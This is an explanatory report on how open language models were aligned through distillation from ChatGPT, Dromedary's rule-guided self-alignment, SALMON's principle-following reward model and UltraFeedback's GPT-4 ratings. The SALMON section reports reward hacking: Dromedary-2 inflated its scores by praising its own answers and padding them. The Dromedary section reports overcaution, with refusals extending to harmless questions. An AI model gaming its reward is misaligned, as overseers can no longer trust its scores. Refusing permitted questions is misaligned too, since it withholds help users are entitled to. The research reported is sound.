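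The team also reported that broad imitation brought no gains on MMLU or on HumanEval, a programming test. But Zheng and colleagues found that training on ShareGPT conversations raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from 35.2% to 47.1% and LLaMA-13B's from 47.0% to 52.1%, and that the gain grew with the amount of data. They made three passes over 370 million tokens, while the Berkeley team made at most one pass over 150 million. That difference might explain the disagreement, though nobody tested it. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, still well above the better Vicuna. Both studies are consistent with the claim that imitation left most of the gap open, but Zheng and colleagues' results contradict the stronger claim that it added nothing.

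### How closely the students copied ChatGPT's style

Crowdworkers rated the broad models highly even though the models had gained no knowledge from imitation. To find out why, the team compared the 13-billion-parameter model's answers with ChatGPT's on several features of style. To set an upper limit on similarity, it also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Feature | Before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
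|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the student's answers matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as ChatGPT's answers matched each other. The student learned the authoritative tone within the first 20 million tokens. In one example, the researchers asked both models how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, while every point in the student's was wrong. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject, and had little time to look it up, could easily have missed the errors.

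The pattern has held for newer models and other teachers. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on large sets of chats from various open models. Each student used bold type, headings and lists about as often as its own teacher. But when one teacher beat another on a benchmark, its student beat the other's student only half the time, as often as chance would predict. Feuer and Hegde concluded that clarity, tone and comprehensiveness pass easily from teacher to student, but knowledge and mathematics do so only if the developer curates data for them.

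### ChatGPT's refusals came too

The students also became less toxic. Gudibande and colleagues gave them sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which tend to draw offensive continuations from language models, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Toxicity fell with more imitation data because the students had learned to decline much as ChatGPT did.

Alpaca's data contained few harmful requests and therefore few refusals to learn from. ShareGPT's users had asked ChatGPT for things it would not do, and the conversations they posted included its refusals. A model trained on those conversations learned some of OpenAI's safety policy without its developer having to write one.

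Gudibande and colleagues counted this as a benefit, and it was one for a small team, but it also meant that OpenAI had set the limits. They also noted that imitation models inherit the proprietary model's weaknesses and biases, and that developers who imitate cannot directly improve on the closed company's design decisions. The toxicity test measures only part of what the models inherit, because a model can avoid offensive language and still take a side on a contested question.

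The things broad imitation copied most reliably included the behaviour a developer concerned with values would most want to decide for itself.

### Cheap annotation, and the case for better base models

Despite the title of their paper, Gudibande and colleagues considered imitation highly effective for a developer who already had a strong base model and wanted to avoid paying people to write training data. They argued that if two companies had equally good base models, either could easily copy the other's persona and behaviour. A company whose only advantage was a private fine-tuning dataset should therefore worry more than one with a better base model.

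"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argued that imitation could not make up for a weak base model. It held that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to bring that knowledge out. Meta had trained the smaller LLaMA models on a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times the largest imitation dataset in the experiment. Matching ChatGPT in general would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, and the Berkeley researchers doubted that collecting one was worthwhile. Larger base models did better on every measure they tried, and they concluded that open developers should put their effort into pretraining.

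Their comparison has a weakness, because moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters requires a company to spend far more on pretraining, whereas LMSYS had trained Vicuna for a few hundred dollars. A university group in 2023 could not realistically build a better base model, but it could imitate ChatGPT or find another source of answers.

The argument also bears on self-alignment, which the Berkeley team did not test. The team cited a warning from John Schulman of OpenAI and others that training a model to give answers beyond its own knowledge teaches it to guess. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers faces this risk whenever they contain information it has not already learned. A model trained on its own answers should face it less often, although the training can still reinforce its errors. Self-alignment would not have supplied the missing knowledge either. So if the Berkeley team was right,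 the case for distillation in 2023 rested more on convenience and good style than on any lasting gain in ability.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" acknowledges that it tested only the simplest form of imitation, supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's text. A developer could instead use the stronger model to rate answers, as several of the best-known open projects later did.

### What changed with reasoning models

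In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first taught a base model to reason by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model learned from its own attempts, without a stronger teacher or human examples of reasoning. Later stages added curated examples, human preferences and safety training.

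DeepSeek then used about 800,000 samples to fine-tune much smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly by trial and error, without R1's answers. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, while the model trained by trial and error solved 47.0%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes this as a choice between two routes that DeepSeek settled by experiment. Few developers have compared the two so directly, and distillation did clearly better, though the comparison covered mathematics and not behaviour or values.

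These gains did not come from style, since a competition problem has one right answer and a confident tone doesn't make a wrong answer correct. The finding that imitation transfers little ability therefore needs qualifying, partly because of the amounts of data involved.

| Training data | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 4.4 million |
| Berkeley's broad dataset | About 87,000 | 150 million |
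| Vicuna, later version | 125,000 | 370 million |
| DeepSeek-R1's samples | 805,000 | 4.3 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 1.2 million | About 10 billion |

(The token counts come from different sources and are only roughly comparable. Lambert, who gives the figure for OpenThoughts 3, puts Alpaca at about 10 million.)

DeepSeek's dataset was nearly 30 times the size of Berkeley's largest. Its samples averaged 5,355 tokens because they included the reasoning as well as the answer. A student model could learn the steps from them, whereas Alpaca and Vicuna were trained mostly on answers.

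*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), from an academic project to build public data for reasoning models, compared four successive models with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on 17,000 examples, solved 12.7% of the problems on AIME 2025. The next two, trained on 114,000 and about a million, solved 25.3% and 38.7%. The fourth, trained on 1.2 million examples from a better recipe, solved 53.3%, some 15 points more than DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. In Berkeley's experiment, by contrast, adding data had made almost no difference.

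DeepSeek's dataset differed in content as well as size. Mathematics and code made up about 92% of its tokens, making it closer to Berkeley's narrow dataset than to its broad one. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that narrow imitation worked. The student models also started from much better base models than LLaMA, as they had recommended. Reasoning distillation succeeded under roughly the conditions they had identified, and Feuer and Hegde's results from the same year suggest that ordinary chat data still transfers mainly style.

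Guha and colleagues also found that their student models learned more from QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, than from R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. Generating several answers to each question let them enlarge the dataset at least sixteenfold without finding new questions. Checking the answers and filtering out bad ones gave no significant improvement.

By then developers had less reason to depend on OpenAI. Lambert points out that closed companies stopped returning their models' full reasoning, so developers turned more often to open models, whose reasoning they could see. A student model might then inherit an open model's values instead of a closed one's. About 178,000 of DeepSeek's samples covered general matters such as writing, role-play and questions about the model itself. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*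 (2025) left the effect of such distillation on a model's "values and personality" to future research. Other researchers have since studied how training data sets a model's values.

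## Dromedary: self-alignment of a 65-billion-parameter model

In May 2023, Zhiqing Sun and seven colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and the University of Massachusetts Amherst released Dromedary, an assistant trained on answers that its own base model had written. They argued that Alpaca and Vicuna still depended indirectly on the human labelling behind OpenAI's models. They wanted a method "independent from the existence of well-aligned LLMs like ChatGPT or GPT-4", for developers who couldn't use such systems or preferred not to.

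### Four stages

In one example, the team illustrates its method, Self-Align, with a question about who is president of the United States in 2025. LLaMA's training data ended well before 2025, so the right response is to say that the model lacks this information.

LLaMA-65B first generated 267,597 questions through the Self-Instruct loop, starting from the same 175 seed tasks that the Alpaca team used. Sun and colleagues then listed 20 kinds of question that a language model can't answer or will probably get wrong, such as those that need live information, legal expertise or knowledge of the future. They wrote one sample of each kind, such as who will win the 2028 presidential election. LLaMA suggested new topics for each kind and wrote another 99,121 questions to fit them.

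Next, LLaMA had to answer the questions. Before each one, Sun and colleagues put about 1,800 tokens of guidance, made up of sixteen rules for an assistant codenamed Watson and five worked examples. For the 2025 question, which is one of these examples, they wrote both "internal thoughts" and an answer by hand. The thoughts note that the assistant's knowledge ends in 2021 and that rules 3 (be helpful), 7 (admit ignorance) and 12 (knowledge is dated) apply. In the answer, the assistant says it can't predict who will be president in 2025, names Joe Biden as president when its knowledge ended, and suggests checking a current source.

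LLaMA continued the pattern for each new question. One question was about the characters in the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*. LLaMA labelled this a future event, cited rule 12 and gave an answer worded almost exactly like the one about the president. The team filtered out low-quality answers and kept 258,878.

In the third stage, the team deleted the rules, examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the bare questions and answers. If x is a question, y an answer and c the guidance, this training moves

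p(y | x) towards p(y | c, x),

so the model learns to answer a question about 2025 as if rule 12 were in front of it. The fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than LLaMA did with the guidance in its prompt.

But its answers were often too short, and some recited an encyclopedia passage without addressing the question. The guidance had taken up most of the text LLaMA could process at once, leaving at most 256 tokens for the thoughts and answer together, which probably encouraged short answers. In the final stage, the team prompted the fine-tuned model to act as "Dromedary (extensive)", a version that gives long, detailed answers, and then fine-tuned the original LLaMA again on 358,777 of these answers. When asked about 2025, the resulting model should still say it lacks the information, but with more background.

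### Values from a few written rules

Only a few of the sixteen rules concern values. Under these, the assistant should discourage illegal, immoral or harmful topics (rule 1), check that a question is valid and ethical (rule 4), and present both sides of a controversy (rule 14). Most of the others concern accuracy, thoroughness and the limits of a text model.

None of the five worked examples or 20 sample questions contains a harmful request, so LLaMA had to apply rule 1 without a demonstration. It applied the rule quite broadly, refusing even to name the most lethal narcotic. When asked for its view of higher education, it labelled the topic controversial, cited rule 14 and gave one argument for specialised university training and one against.

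The finished model was much more cautious than Alpaca. When the team asked both models how to get into someone else's online accounts, Alpaca suggested malware and phishing, while Dromedary refused and warned of the legal penalties. Rule 1 calls for such a refusal, and a developer could rewrite the rule.

Sun and colleagues left testing the effect of adding or removing a rule for future work. It is therefore unclear how much of Dromedary's behaviour came from the rules and how much from what LLaMA had already learned about the word "harmful".

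The rules also failed in some cases. Rule 9, a worked example and a sample question all dealt with requests for live information such as the weather. Yet when the team asked about the weather in New York, the final model gave the city's population and land area. Vicuna correctly explained that it had no live information. Dromedary's mistake may have come from a conflict with rule 8, under which the assistant should recite relevant passages when a question mentions something covered by Wikipedia.

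### Traces of ChatGPT

No OpenAI model wrote Dromedary's training answers, but ChatGPT seems to have influenced the people who wrote the worked examples. The example answer about 2025 opens with "As an AI language model", a phrase also used by Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT outputs. The answer also gives September 2021 as the assistant's knowledge cutoff. That was the cutoff for OpenAI's models at the time, but Meta had trained LLaMA on Wikipedia pages from as late as summer 2022.

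Sun and colleagues also drew on Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's Bing chatbot for their principles. They used 910 short exchanges adapted from the Vicuna project to teach Dromedary its name. They still wanted an assistant that sounded like ChatGPT, although they had stopped using OpenAI's outputs as training answers.

### Better than Alpaca, worse than Vicuna

The team tested Dromedary on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Automatic judges, run through OpenAI's API, marked whether each written answer was truthful and informative, as two separate judgments. The team also used a helpful-honest-harmless (HHH) test with about 200 pairs of answers, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the better answer in each pair.

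| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful | TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | HHH overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-65B (final) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Dromedary-65B (before the last stage) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Alpaca-65B (reproduced) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.60 | 0.59 | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.84 | 0.84 | – |
| ChatGPT | – | – | 0.87 |

The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative, because Sun and colleagues trained their own 65-billion-parameter Alpaca from the same base and in a similar way. Dromedary beat it on both tests and slightly outscored text-davinci-003, which had written Alpaca's data. Most of the gain on HHH came from harmlessness, where untuned LLaMA scored 0.71, Alpaca 0.76 and Dromedary 0.91. The three models were within two points of each other on helpfulness. However, Dromedary had about seven times as many training examples as Alpaca, and Alpaca's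 data included few harmful requests.

The four-point gap between Dromedary and ChatGPT on HHH amounts to about eight questions and could be due to chance. Vicuna, with a fifth of Dromedary's parameters, leads it on TruthfulQA by too much for chance to explain. About a tenth of Dromedary's answers were truthful but uninformative, while Vicuna gave hardly any such answers. Dromedary's sample answers show the same tendency. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that it could not provide an answer and suggested a library. Text-davinci-003 answered that eating socks had no known benefits.

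GPT-4 rated Dromedary above Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but below Vicuna and ChatGPT on the 80 questions LMSYS had used to evaluate Vicuna. Dromedary did better than Vicuna on estimation, hypothetical questions, coding and mathematics, where its larger base model probably helped. It did worse on writing, roleplay, common sense and general knowledge. GPT-4's bias toward ChatGPT's style may have lowered Dromedary's scores there, but it can't explain the TruthfulQA result, which came from different judges. The team left human evaluation for later.

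In May 2023, these results favoured distillation as a method for developers. Self-alignment had produced better results than training on text-davinci-003's answers, but developers could by then get ChatGPT's better answers for free from ShareGPT, and a much smaller model trained on those answers had outscored Dromedary.

### The "verbose tax"

The final stage improved Dromedary's written answers but lowered its multiple-choice scores. Sun and colleagues did not identify the cause of this trade-off, which they called a "verbose tax" after the "alignment tax", a loss of ability that can come with training a model to behave well.

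One possible explanation is that the tests measure something the final stage doesn't train. In the HHH test, the researchers supply the start of a reply, "Sure! The correct option would be", and compare the probabilities the model gives to A and B as the next word. Training on long answers gives a model very little practice at making a one-word choice. The final model also learned from the rules less directly, since it was trained on the answers of a model that had itself been trained on the rule-guided ones.

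The loss on HHH was small, and nearly all of it fell in a miscellaneous category of about 50 questions, where the score dropped from 0.88 to 0.81, a difference of three or four questions. For a chatbot, that was a reasonable trade for fuller answers, especially when GPT-4 was the judge and tended to rate longer answers higher.

Dromedary's best multiple-choice result was 69% on TruthfulQA, above the figure OpenAI had published for GPT-4, but the two scores may not be comparable. The Dromedary team scored each option by asking the model whether that option was true or false, and OpenAI had not revealed how it ranked the options for GPT-4.

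### Why the base model had to be large

Sun and colleagues did not compare base models of different sizes, but their method suggests why they chose the largest LLaMA. Unlike in distillation, the base model had to follow sixteen rules from a prompt, pick the relevant ones and write a usable answer before any fine-tuning. It also had to supply all the facts, and the team acknowledged that gaps in LLaMA's knowledge would become gaps in Dromedary's.

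LLaMA-65B's size made the work awkward for a small team. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 130 gigabytes, so loading it requires at least five GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each, while the 7-billion-parameter version fits on one gaming card.

### What a small team would have paid

Sun and colleagues did not report how many processor hours the original Dromedary took, but its settings indicate the scale. LLaMA answered about 367,000 questions, each preceded by 1,800 tokens of guidance, and the intermediate model then wrote 359,000 longer answers of up to 512 tokens. Fine-tuning took 335 steps in the third stage and 465 in the fourth, with 768 examples per step.

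The hardware figures for its successor, Dromedary-2, are clearer. *Training Experiences*, the guide in the project's code repository, reserves 64 machines, each with six 32-gigabyte processors, for up to six hours to write the answers. It then reserves one machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors for up to a day of fine-tuning. These job time limits allow at most 2,304 processor-hours for writing and 192 for fine-tuning, but actual use may have been lower.

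The fine-tuning allowance matches what LMSYS used for Vicuna. SkyPilot, a tool for renting cloud hardware, has a recipe for retraining Vicuna on Meta's later Llama 2 for about $300.

The extra cost of self-alignment comes from generating the answers. If the older 32-gigabyte processors rented for $1 to $3 an hour, the full allowance of about 2,300 processor-hours would have cost about $2,300 to $6,900. Dromedary-2 used roughly 150,000 questions, and buying that many answers at Alpaca's price of just under a cent each would have cost about $1,440. The model behind ChatGPT was even cheaper, at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens in spring 2023. At an average of 373 tokens each, the answers would have cost a little over $100, plus a small charge for the questions.

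Self-alignment therefore cost at most a few thousand dollars more, which a funded academic group could have paid. Time was a more serious obstacle. A group with one six-processor machine would have needed up to 16 days to generate the answers, and more time whenever it revised its rules. A group that distilled ChatGPT could download its training data in an afternoon.

### Free of OpenAI, bound by Meta

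Dromedary did not give developers a model they could sell, which might have made the extra work worthwhile. It inherited LLaMA's noncommercial licence, and CMU and IBM's *Dromedary Model Card* lists research as the model's primary use. The page's metadata lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but this conflicts with the card's text. The team released only its changes to LLaMA's weights, so users had to get the original weights from Meta. It also put the training data under a noncommercial licence.

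OpenAI's ban on training competing models did not apply to the answers used to train Dromedary, because LLaMA had generated them. But companies still could not use Dromedary in commercial products, because Meta's licence for LLaMA prohibited it. Smaller base models with more permissive licences existed, such as GPT-J, which Databricks had used for Dolly, but probably none could follow Sun and colleagues' guidance as well as LLaMA-65B. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters and a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

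### SALMON: a reward model that reads principles

Dromedary's training had no stage that compared better and worse answers. The team added one in October 2023. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built Dromedary-2 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to test whether AI feedback could entirely replace human feedback, for helpfulness as well as safety, without starting from a model already trained with RLHF.

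They first simplified Self-Align. They replaced the generated questions with ones from ShareGPT and three other public collections, without using the accompanying answers. They also added a sixth worked example, from LMSYS's code, in which the answer opens with an overview, gives details in a list and ends with a summary. This made the stage for longer answers unnecessary and helped the self-aligned model sound more like ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues credited the idea to a study by Gudibande and colleagues, which warned against imitation and had found the same structure in ChatGPT's answers.

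An ordinary reward model scores an answer using only the question and the answer. SALMON's reward model also takes a list of principles as input, so a developer can change what it rewards by editing the list.

1. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers, A and B, to each of about 9,800 questions.
2. The same model judged the answers against each of ten principles. Its score for a principle was log P(A) − log P(B), where P is the probability it gave to choosing that answer, averaged over both orders to reduce position bias.
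3. For each training example, the researchers drew several principles at random and reversed some of them, so that a rule against offensive content might become a rule in favour of it.
4. The principle with the widest gap decided which answer counted as better.

Suppose answer A scores 2 for concision, 3 for ethics and 6 for specificity, while answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. The gap is widest for ethics, where B leads. If the researchers have reversed the ethics principle, A counts as better. Such reversals teach the reward model to apply whatever principles it is given, instead of learning one fixed idea of a good answer.

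During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues usually drew three of fourteen principles for each question. Dromedary-2 soon learned to earn high scores without improving. It gave general advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers and added examples nobody had asked for. In ordinary RLHF, developers deal with this by collecting new human comparisons, but the researchers instead wrote a new principle against each behavior.

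They also tested the reward model by adding a sentence of self-praise to answers in a set of human comparisons. With only principles about helpfulness, its agreement with the human choices fell from 72.1% to 17.3%. When the principles included a rule against an assistant commenting on its own response, agreement was 89.8%. A developer could correct this fault by writing a sentence, which is good evidence that principles can give developers real control.

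### How Dromedary-2 scored

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2, 70B | 7.4 | 88.3% |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | – |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 6.9 | 92.7% |
| Vicuna, 33B | 7.1 | 89.0% |
| ChatGPT | 7.9 | 89.4% |

Dromedary-2 beat Meta's Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench but lost to it on AlpacaEval, where the baseline was text-davinci-003. Its results were close to those of the distilled Vicuna, which had half as many parameters. On TruthfulQA, 84% of its answers were both truthful and informative, the same as Vicuna-13B's. Self-alignment had largely closed the quality gap that Dromedary had shown in May, at least for a very large model.

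Some of the gain may have come from length. Sun and colleagues found that their self-aligned model sometimes couldn't tell which of two answers was more helpful, so they added a bonus of

5 × (answer length in tokens / 1,024)

to the reward for general questions. A 500-token answer thus earned about two points more than a 100-token one. If the bonus was on the same scale as the reward model's scores, that is equivalent to the reward model being 88% sure that the longer answer was better. They justified it partly by the preference for long answers that users and well-trained assistants had shown. For reasoning problems, they penalised length instead.

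### The human preferences underneath

Dromedary-2 depended on human preference data, although Sun and colleagues described it as needing six examples and 31 principles, and their comparison table lists it as using no human preference annotations. Before they trained the reward model on its own judgements, they trained it on 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic and another 160,000 from a Stanford dataset based on Reddit votes. They did not pay for any of this data, and none of it came from OpenAI.

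The human data seems to have mattered most for judgements about harm. When the researchers asked the self-aligned model which of two answers in Anthropic's data was less harmful, it agreed with the human choice 54.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The reward model agreed 70.3% of the time after training on the existing comparisons alone. Adding the principle-based training, with principles about safety, raised this only to 71.2%. The test favours human data, because the test data comes from the same collection as half of the comparisons. Dromedary-2 probably learned part of its idea of harm from Anthropic's crowdworkers, and a developer can't edit their choices any more easily than ChatGPT's refusals.

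Sun and colleagues also tested whether different principles produce different models. They trained the base Llama 2 three times, once each with principles about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and ran the HHH test on each version. Every version improved on the quality it was trained for, but only by two or three points, which is one or two questions in each category. These gains were too small to show that a developer could set a model's values this way.

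### Few people built on either model

NeurIPS accepted the Dromedary paper as a spotlight in 2023, but developers took less interest. Ecosyste.ms' *Dromedary* listed 1,125 stars and 87 forks for the code repository in October 2024, compared with more than 4,000 forks for Alpaca's. The last change to the code was in October 2023. *Dromedary-65B-LoRA GGML* lists compressed versions for home computers, so some people evidently wanted to run the model, though not necessarily to build on it. The idea of putting written principles in a prompt did spread, including to UltraFeedback, a dataset that relied on GPT-4's ratings.

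Nobody seems to have recorded why developers passed over Dromedary and Dromedary-2, but the models' size is a likely reason. Zephyr, which Hugging Face trained with GPT-4's ratings and released in the same month as Dromedary-2, scored about the same on MT-Bench with a tenth of the parameters. Dromedary also had a noncommercial licence and scored lower than Vicuna. Developers who wanted only the method could have used the team's published code, but they would still have needed a base model that could follow a long list of rules before any fine-tuning.

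## UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the rater

In autumn 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University and several partners released UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored about 256,000 answers from 17 chat models. Alpaca and Vicuna had been trained without a preference stage. UltraFeedback let developers add one without hiring annotators or paying OpenAI, because the Tsinghua team had already paid for the ratings.

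In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explained that companies with closed models widely trained on feedback while open developers hardly did, mainly because they lacked data. Money, time and annotators' knowledge limited how much human feedback anyone could collect, and existing human datasets were small or covered a single task such as summarisation. They also found earlier AI feedback too narrow. They thought Constitutional AI covered too few subjects, and another project, SelFee, had collected written critiques without scores.

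These are reasons to prefer an AI rater to human raters, but not to prefer GPT-4 to an open model. Cui and colleagues did not report considering an open rater, but they wrote that AI feedback gets better as the model giving it becomes more capable. They listed their assumption that models like GPT-4 rate fairly as a limitation.

Open models were probably not good enough to rate answers at the time. LMSYS had found that Vicuna-13B rarely gave the same verdict when the order of two answers was swapped. Cui and colleagues had several models write critiques, which GPT-4 then scored out of 7. ChatGPT averaged 6.17, Vicuna-13B 5.28 and Llama 2 13B Chat 5.03. Another 13B Llama 2 model averaged 5.92 after the team trained it on GPT-4's critiques, so an open model could learn to write critiques, but this one relied on GPT-4 to do so.

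### Four answers to each prompt

UltraFeedback uses 63,967 prompts. It takes 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two public collections of instructions. The other 24,000 or so come from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks, TruthfulQA, and FalseQA, whose questions contain false premises.

UltraFeedback randomly chose four models from its pool of 17 to answer each prompt. The pool included GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, along with 14 open models that ranged from Alpaca-7B to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Several of the open models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, had learned from OpenAI models' answers. UltraFeedback included large and small versions of the same model so that answers in one style would vary in quality. Otherwise, a student model might learn to treat the style as a sign of quality.

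To vary the answers further, the team put a short principle in front of each prompt, an idea borrowed from Dromedary and from Orca, a Microsoft project that trained a model on GPT-4's explanations. The researchers wrote four principles by hand, on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and stating one's confidence, and had GPT-4 write ten more for each. One handwritten principle is for the assistant to use words like "I guess" when unsure, and another is for it to end with a confidence percentage.

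Dromedary's rules had directly shaped its training answers, but UltraFeedback's principles only added variety, and GPT-4's scores determined which answers a student model should imitate. An answer could follow its principle, score badly and become an example to avoid. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026), a later rebuild of the dataset, dropped the principle about confidence percentages because raters might mark down answers that expressed doubt.

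### From scores to a preference pair

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether its confidence matched its accuracy) and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues used four techniques to make the scores more consistent.

- They asked about each quality separately, because a single overall mark leaves the rater to decide what counts.
- They gave GPT-4 a rubric describing each score. For instruction-following, 1 means that the answer is irrelevant and 5 that it meets every requirement.
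- They showed GPT-4 all four answers together, so that it would apply the same standard to each.
- They required a reason for every score.

In separate requests, GPT-4 acted as a teacher, criticised one answer at a time and gave it an overall mark out of 10.

In one example, a ShareGPT user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following as follows.

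| Model | Approximate length | Main advice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 50 words | Morning or afternoon | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 words | With a meal containing fat | 4 |
| UltraLM-13B | 190 words | Morning or early afternoon | 5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 280 words | A list of four guidelines | 5 |

GPT-4 rated its own answer below a 13-billion-parameter model's, so it wasn't favouring itself here. But it criticised its answer because it "could provide more detail", and criticised Falcon's for the same reason. The user had asked only for the general consensus, which a short answer can give. One example doesn't prove a bias towards length, but it fits the other evidence that GPT-4 tends to reward longer answers.

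Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores and compared all the answers to a prompt with one another. Four answers make six pairs, but the whole dataset yielded 340,025, fewer than six per prompt, presumably because they left out ties. Hugging Face, which made the best-known version for training its Zephyr model, kept only one pair per prompt. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Hugging Face used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. For the vitamin D question, the pair might be Llama 2's list and Falcon's two sentences, from which a student would learn to write long lists. If the pair were Llama 2's answer and UltraLM's, which GPT-4 had scored equally on this quality, the student would learn very little.

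### A bill of about $25,000

Cui and colleagues did not state what they paid OpenAI, but their token counts allow an estimate. Prompts averaged 185 tokens, answers 305 and critiques 143. For most of 2023, OpenAI's list price for GPT-4 was $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. The estimate below also assumes 400 tokens of rubric per rating request, 60 tokens for each score and its reason, and 250 tokens of instructions per critique request.

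| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost each | Requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score four answers on one quality | 1,805 | 240 | $0.069 | 256,000 | $17,500 |
| Criticise one answer | 740 | 143 | $0.031 | 256,000 | $7,900 |

The total is about $25,000, and doubling the assumed length of the rubrics would add only $3,000. The scores alone come to about five cents for each of the 340,025 pairs.

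Human labels vary much more in price. Dubois and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison in 2023, and the top of Lambert's range for 2026 is ten dollars or more.

| Price of a human comparison | One per prompt | All 340,025 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $19,000 | $102,000 |
| $1 | $64,000 | $340,000 |
| $10 | $640,000 | $3.4 million |

At the lowest price, paying crowdworkers to compare one pair of responses per prompt would have cost about as much as GPT-4's scores, and Hugging Face used only one pair per prompt. But those crowdworkers would not have scored four qualities or written reasons for 30 cents, and more careful annotators would have cost many times more. GPT-4 therefore saved the Tsinghua team a lot of money only if the team wanted detailed feedback or skilled raters. Even with GPT-4, the team limited the dataset to single exchanges because it lacked time and money.

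Other developers who wanted preference data in late 2023 could download UltraFeedback for free, whereas judging answers with an open model required them to choose, test and run one. As with Vicuna's conversations from ShareGPT, later users probably cared more about the convenience of existing data than about what it had cost to produce.

### Whose values the scores record

Cui and colleagues wrote that, at sufficient scale, "preference data reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators". In UltraFeedback the annotator was GPT-4, which used rubrics the Tsinghua team had written. Anyone can read and rewrite those rubrics, which gives developers more control than they get from copying ChatGPT's answers. But they can't inspect how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to interpret words such as "helpful". In 2023, a developer who changed a rubric also had to pay OpenAI to apply it.

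Harmlessness was not one of the four criteria. Cui and colleagues did not aim to include safety-related conversations, and they warned that models trained on the data might still produce toxic or unethical text if prompted to. Cost doesn't explain the omission, since scoring every answer on a fifth quality would have cost about $4,400 on the estimate above.

The rubrics could count against a refusal. Melikidze and colleagues reprint all four. The honesty rubric gives 3 to an answer that declines or admits ignorance, the same as a confident answer with minor errors, and 5 to a correct and confident answer. The instruction-following rubric gives 1 to an answer that doesn't address the request, and none of the rubrics makes an exception for requests that an assistant should turn down. Read literally, they would rate detailed and accurate instructions for a crime above a polite refusal. GPT-4's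 own safety training may have led it to rate refusals higher than the rubrics called for, but in that case the ratings relied on OpenAI's judgement about refusals because the Tsinghua team hadn't provided for them.

*Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with UltraFeedback's choice in 73.0% and 74.6% of cases, but a model trained to judge safety agreed in only 45.2%. The paper concludes that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The result is weaker evidence that the labels favour unsafe answers, because 45.2% is close to chance and two answers on a topic like vitamins may hardly differ in safety. It does suggest that a developer could learn very little about safety from this dataset.

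### How well GPT-4 predicted human choices

To test the ratings, the Tsinghua team trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, and ran it on four datasets in which people had chosen between two answers. The figures show how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| Open reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SteamSHP | 54.5% |
| Moss | 58.3% |
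| Ziya | 60.1% |
| UltraRM, trained on UltraFeedback alone | 66.8% |
| UltraRM, trained on UltraFeedback and human data | 71.0% |

The 71.0% score depends heavily on human labels. More than half of the 750,000 comparisons used to train that version came from three human datasets, which also supplied three of the four tests. Neither version of UltraRM had trained on the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, where the version with human data scored 65.2% and the one without scored 65.1%. The version trained only on GPT-4's ratings therefore predicted unfamiliar human choices about as well as the one trained on the mixture, though both were wrong about a third of the time.

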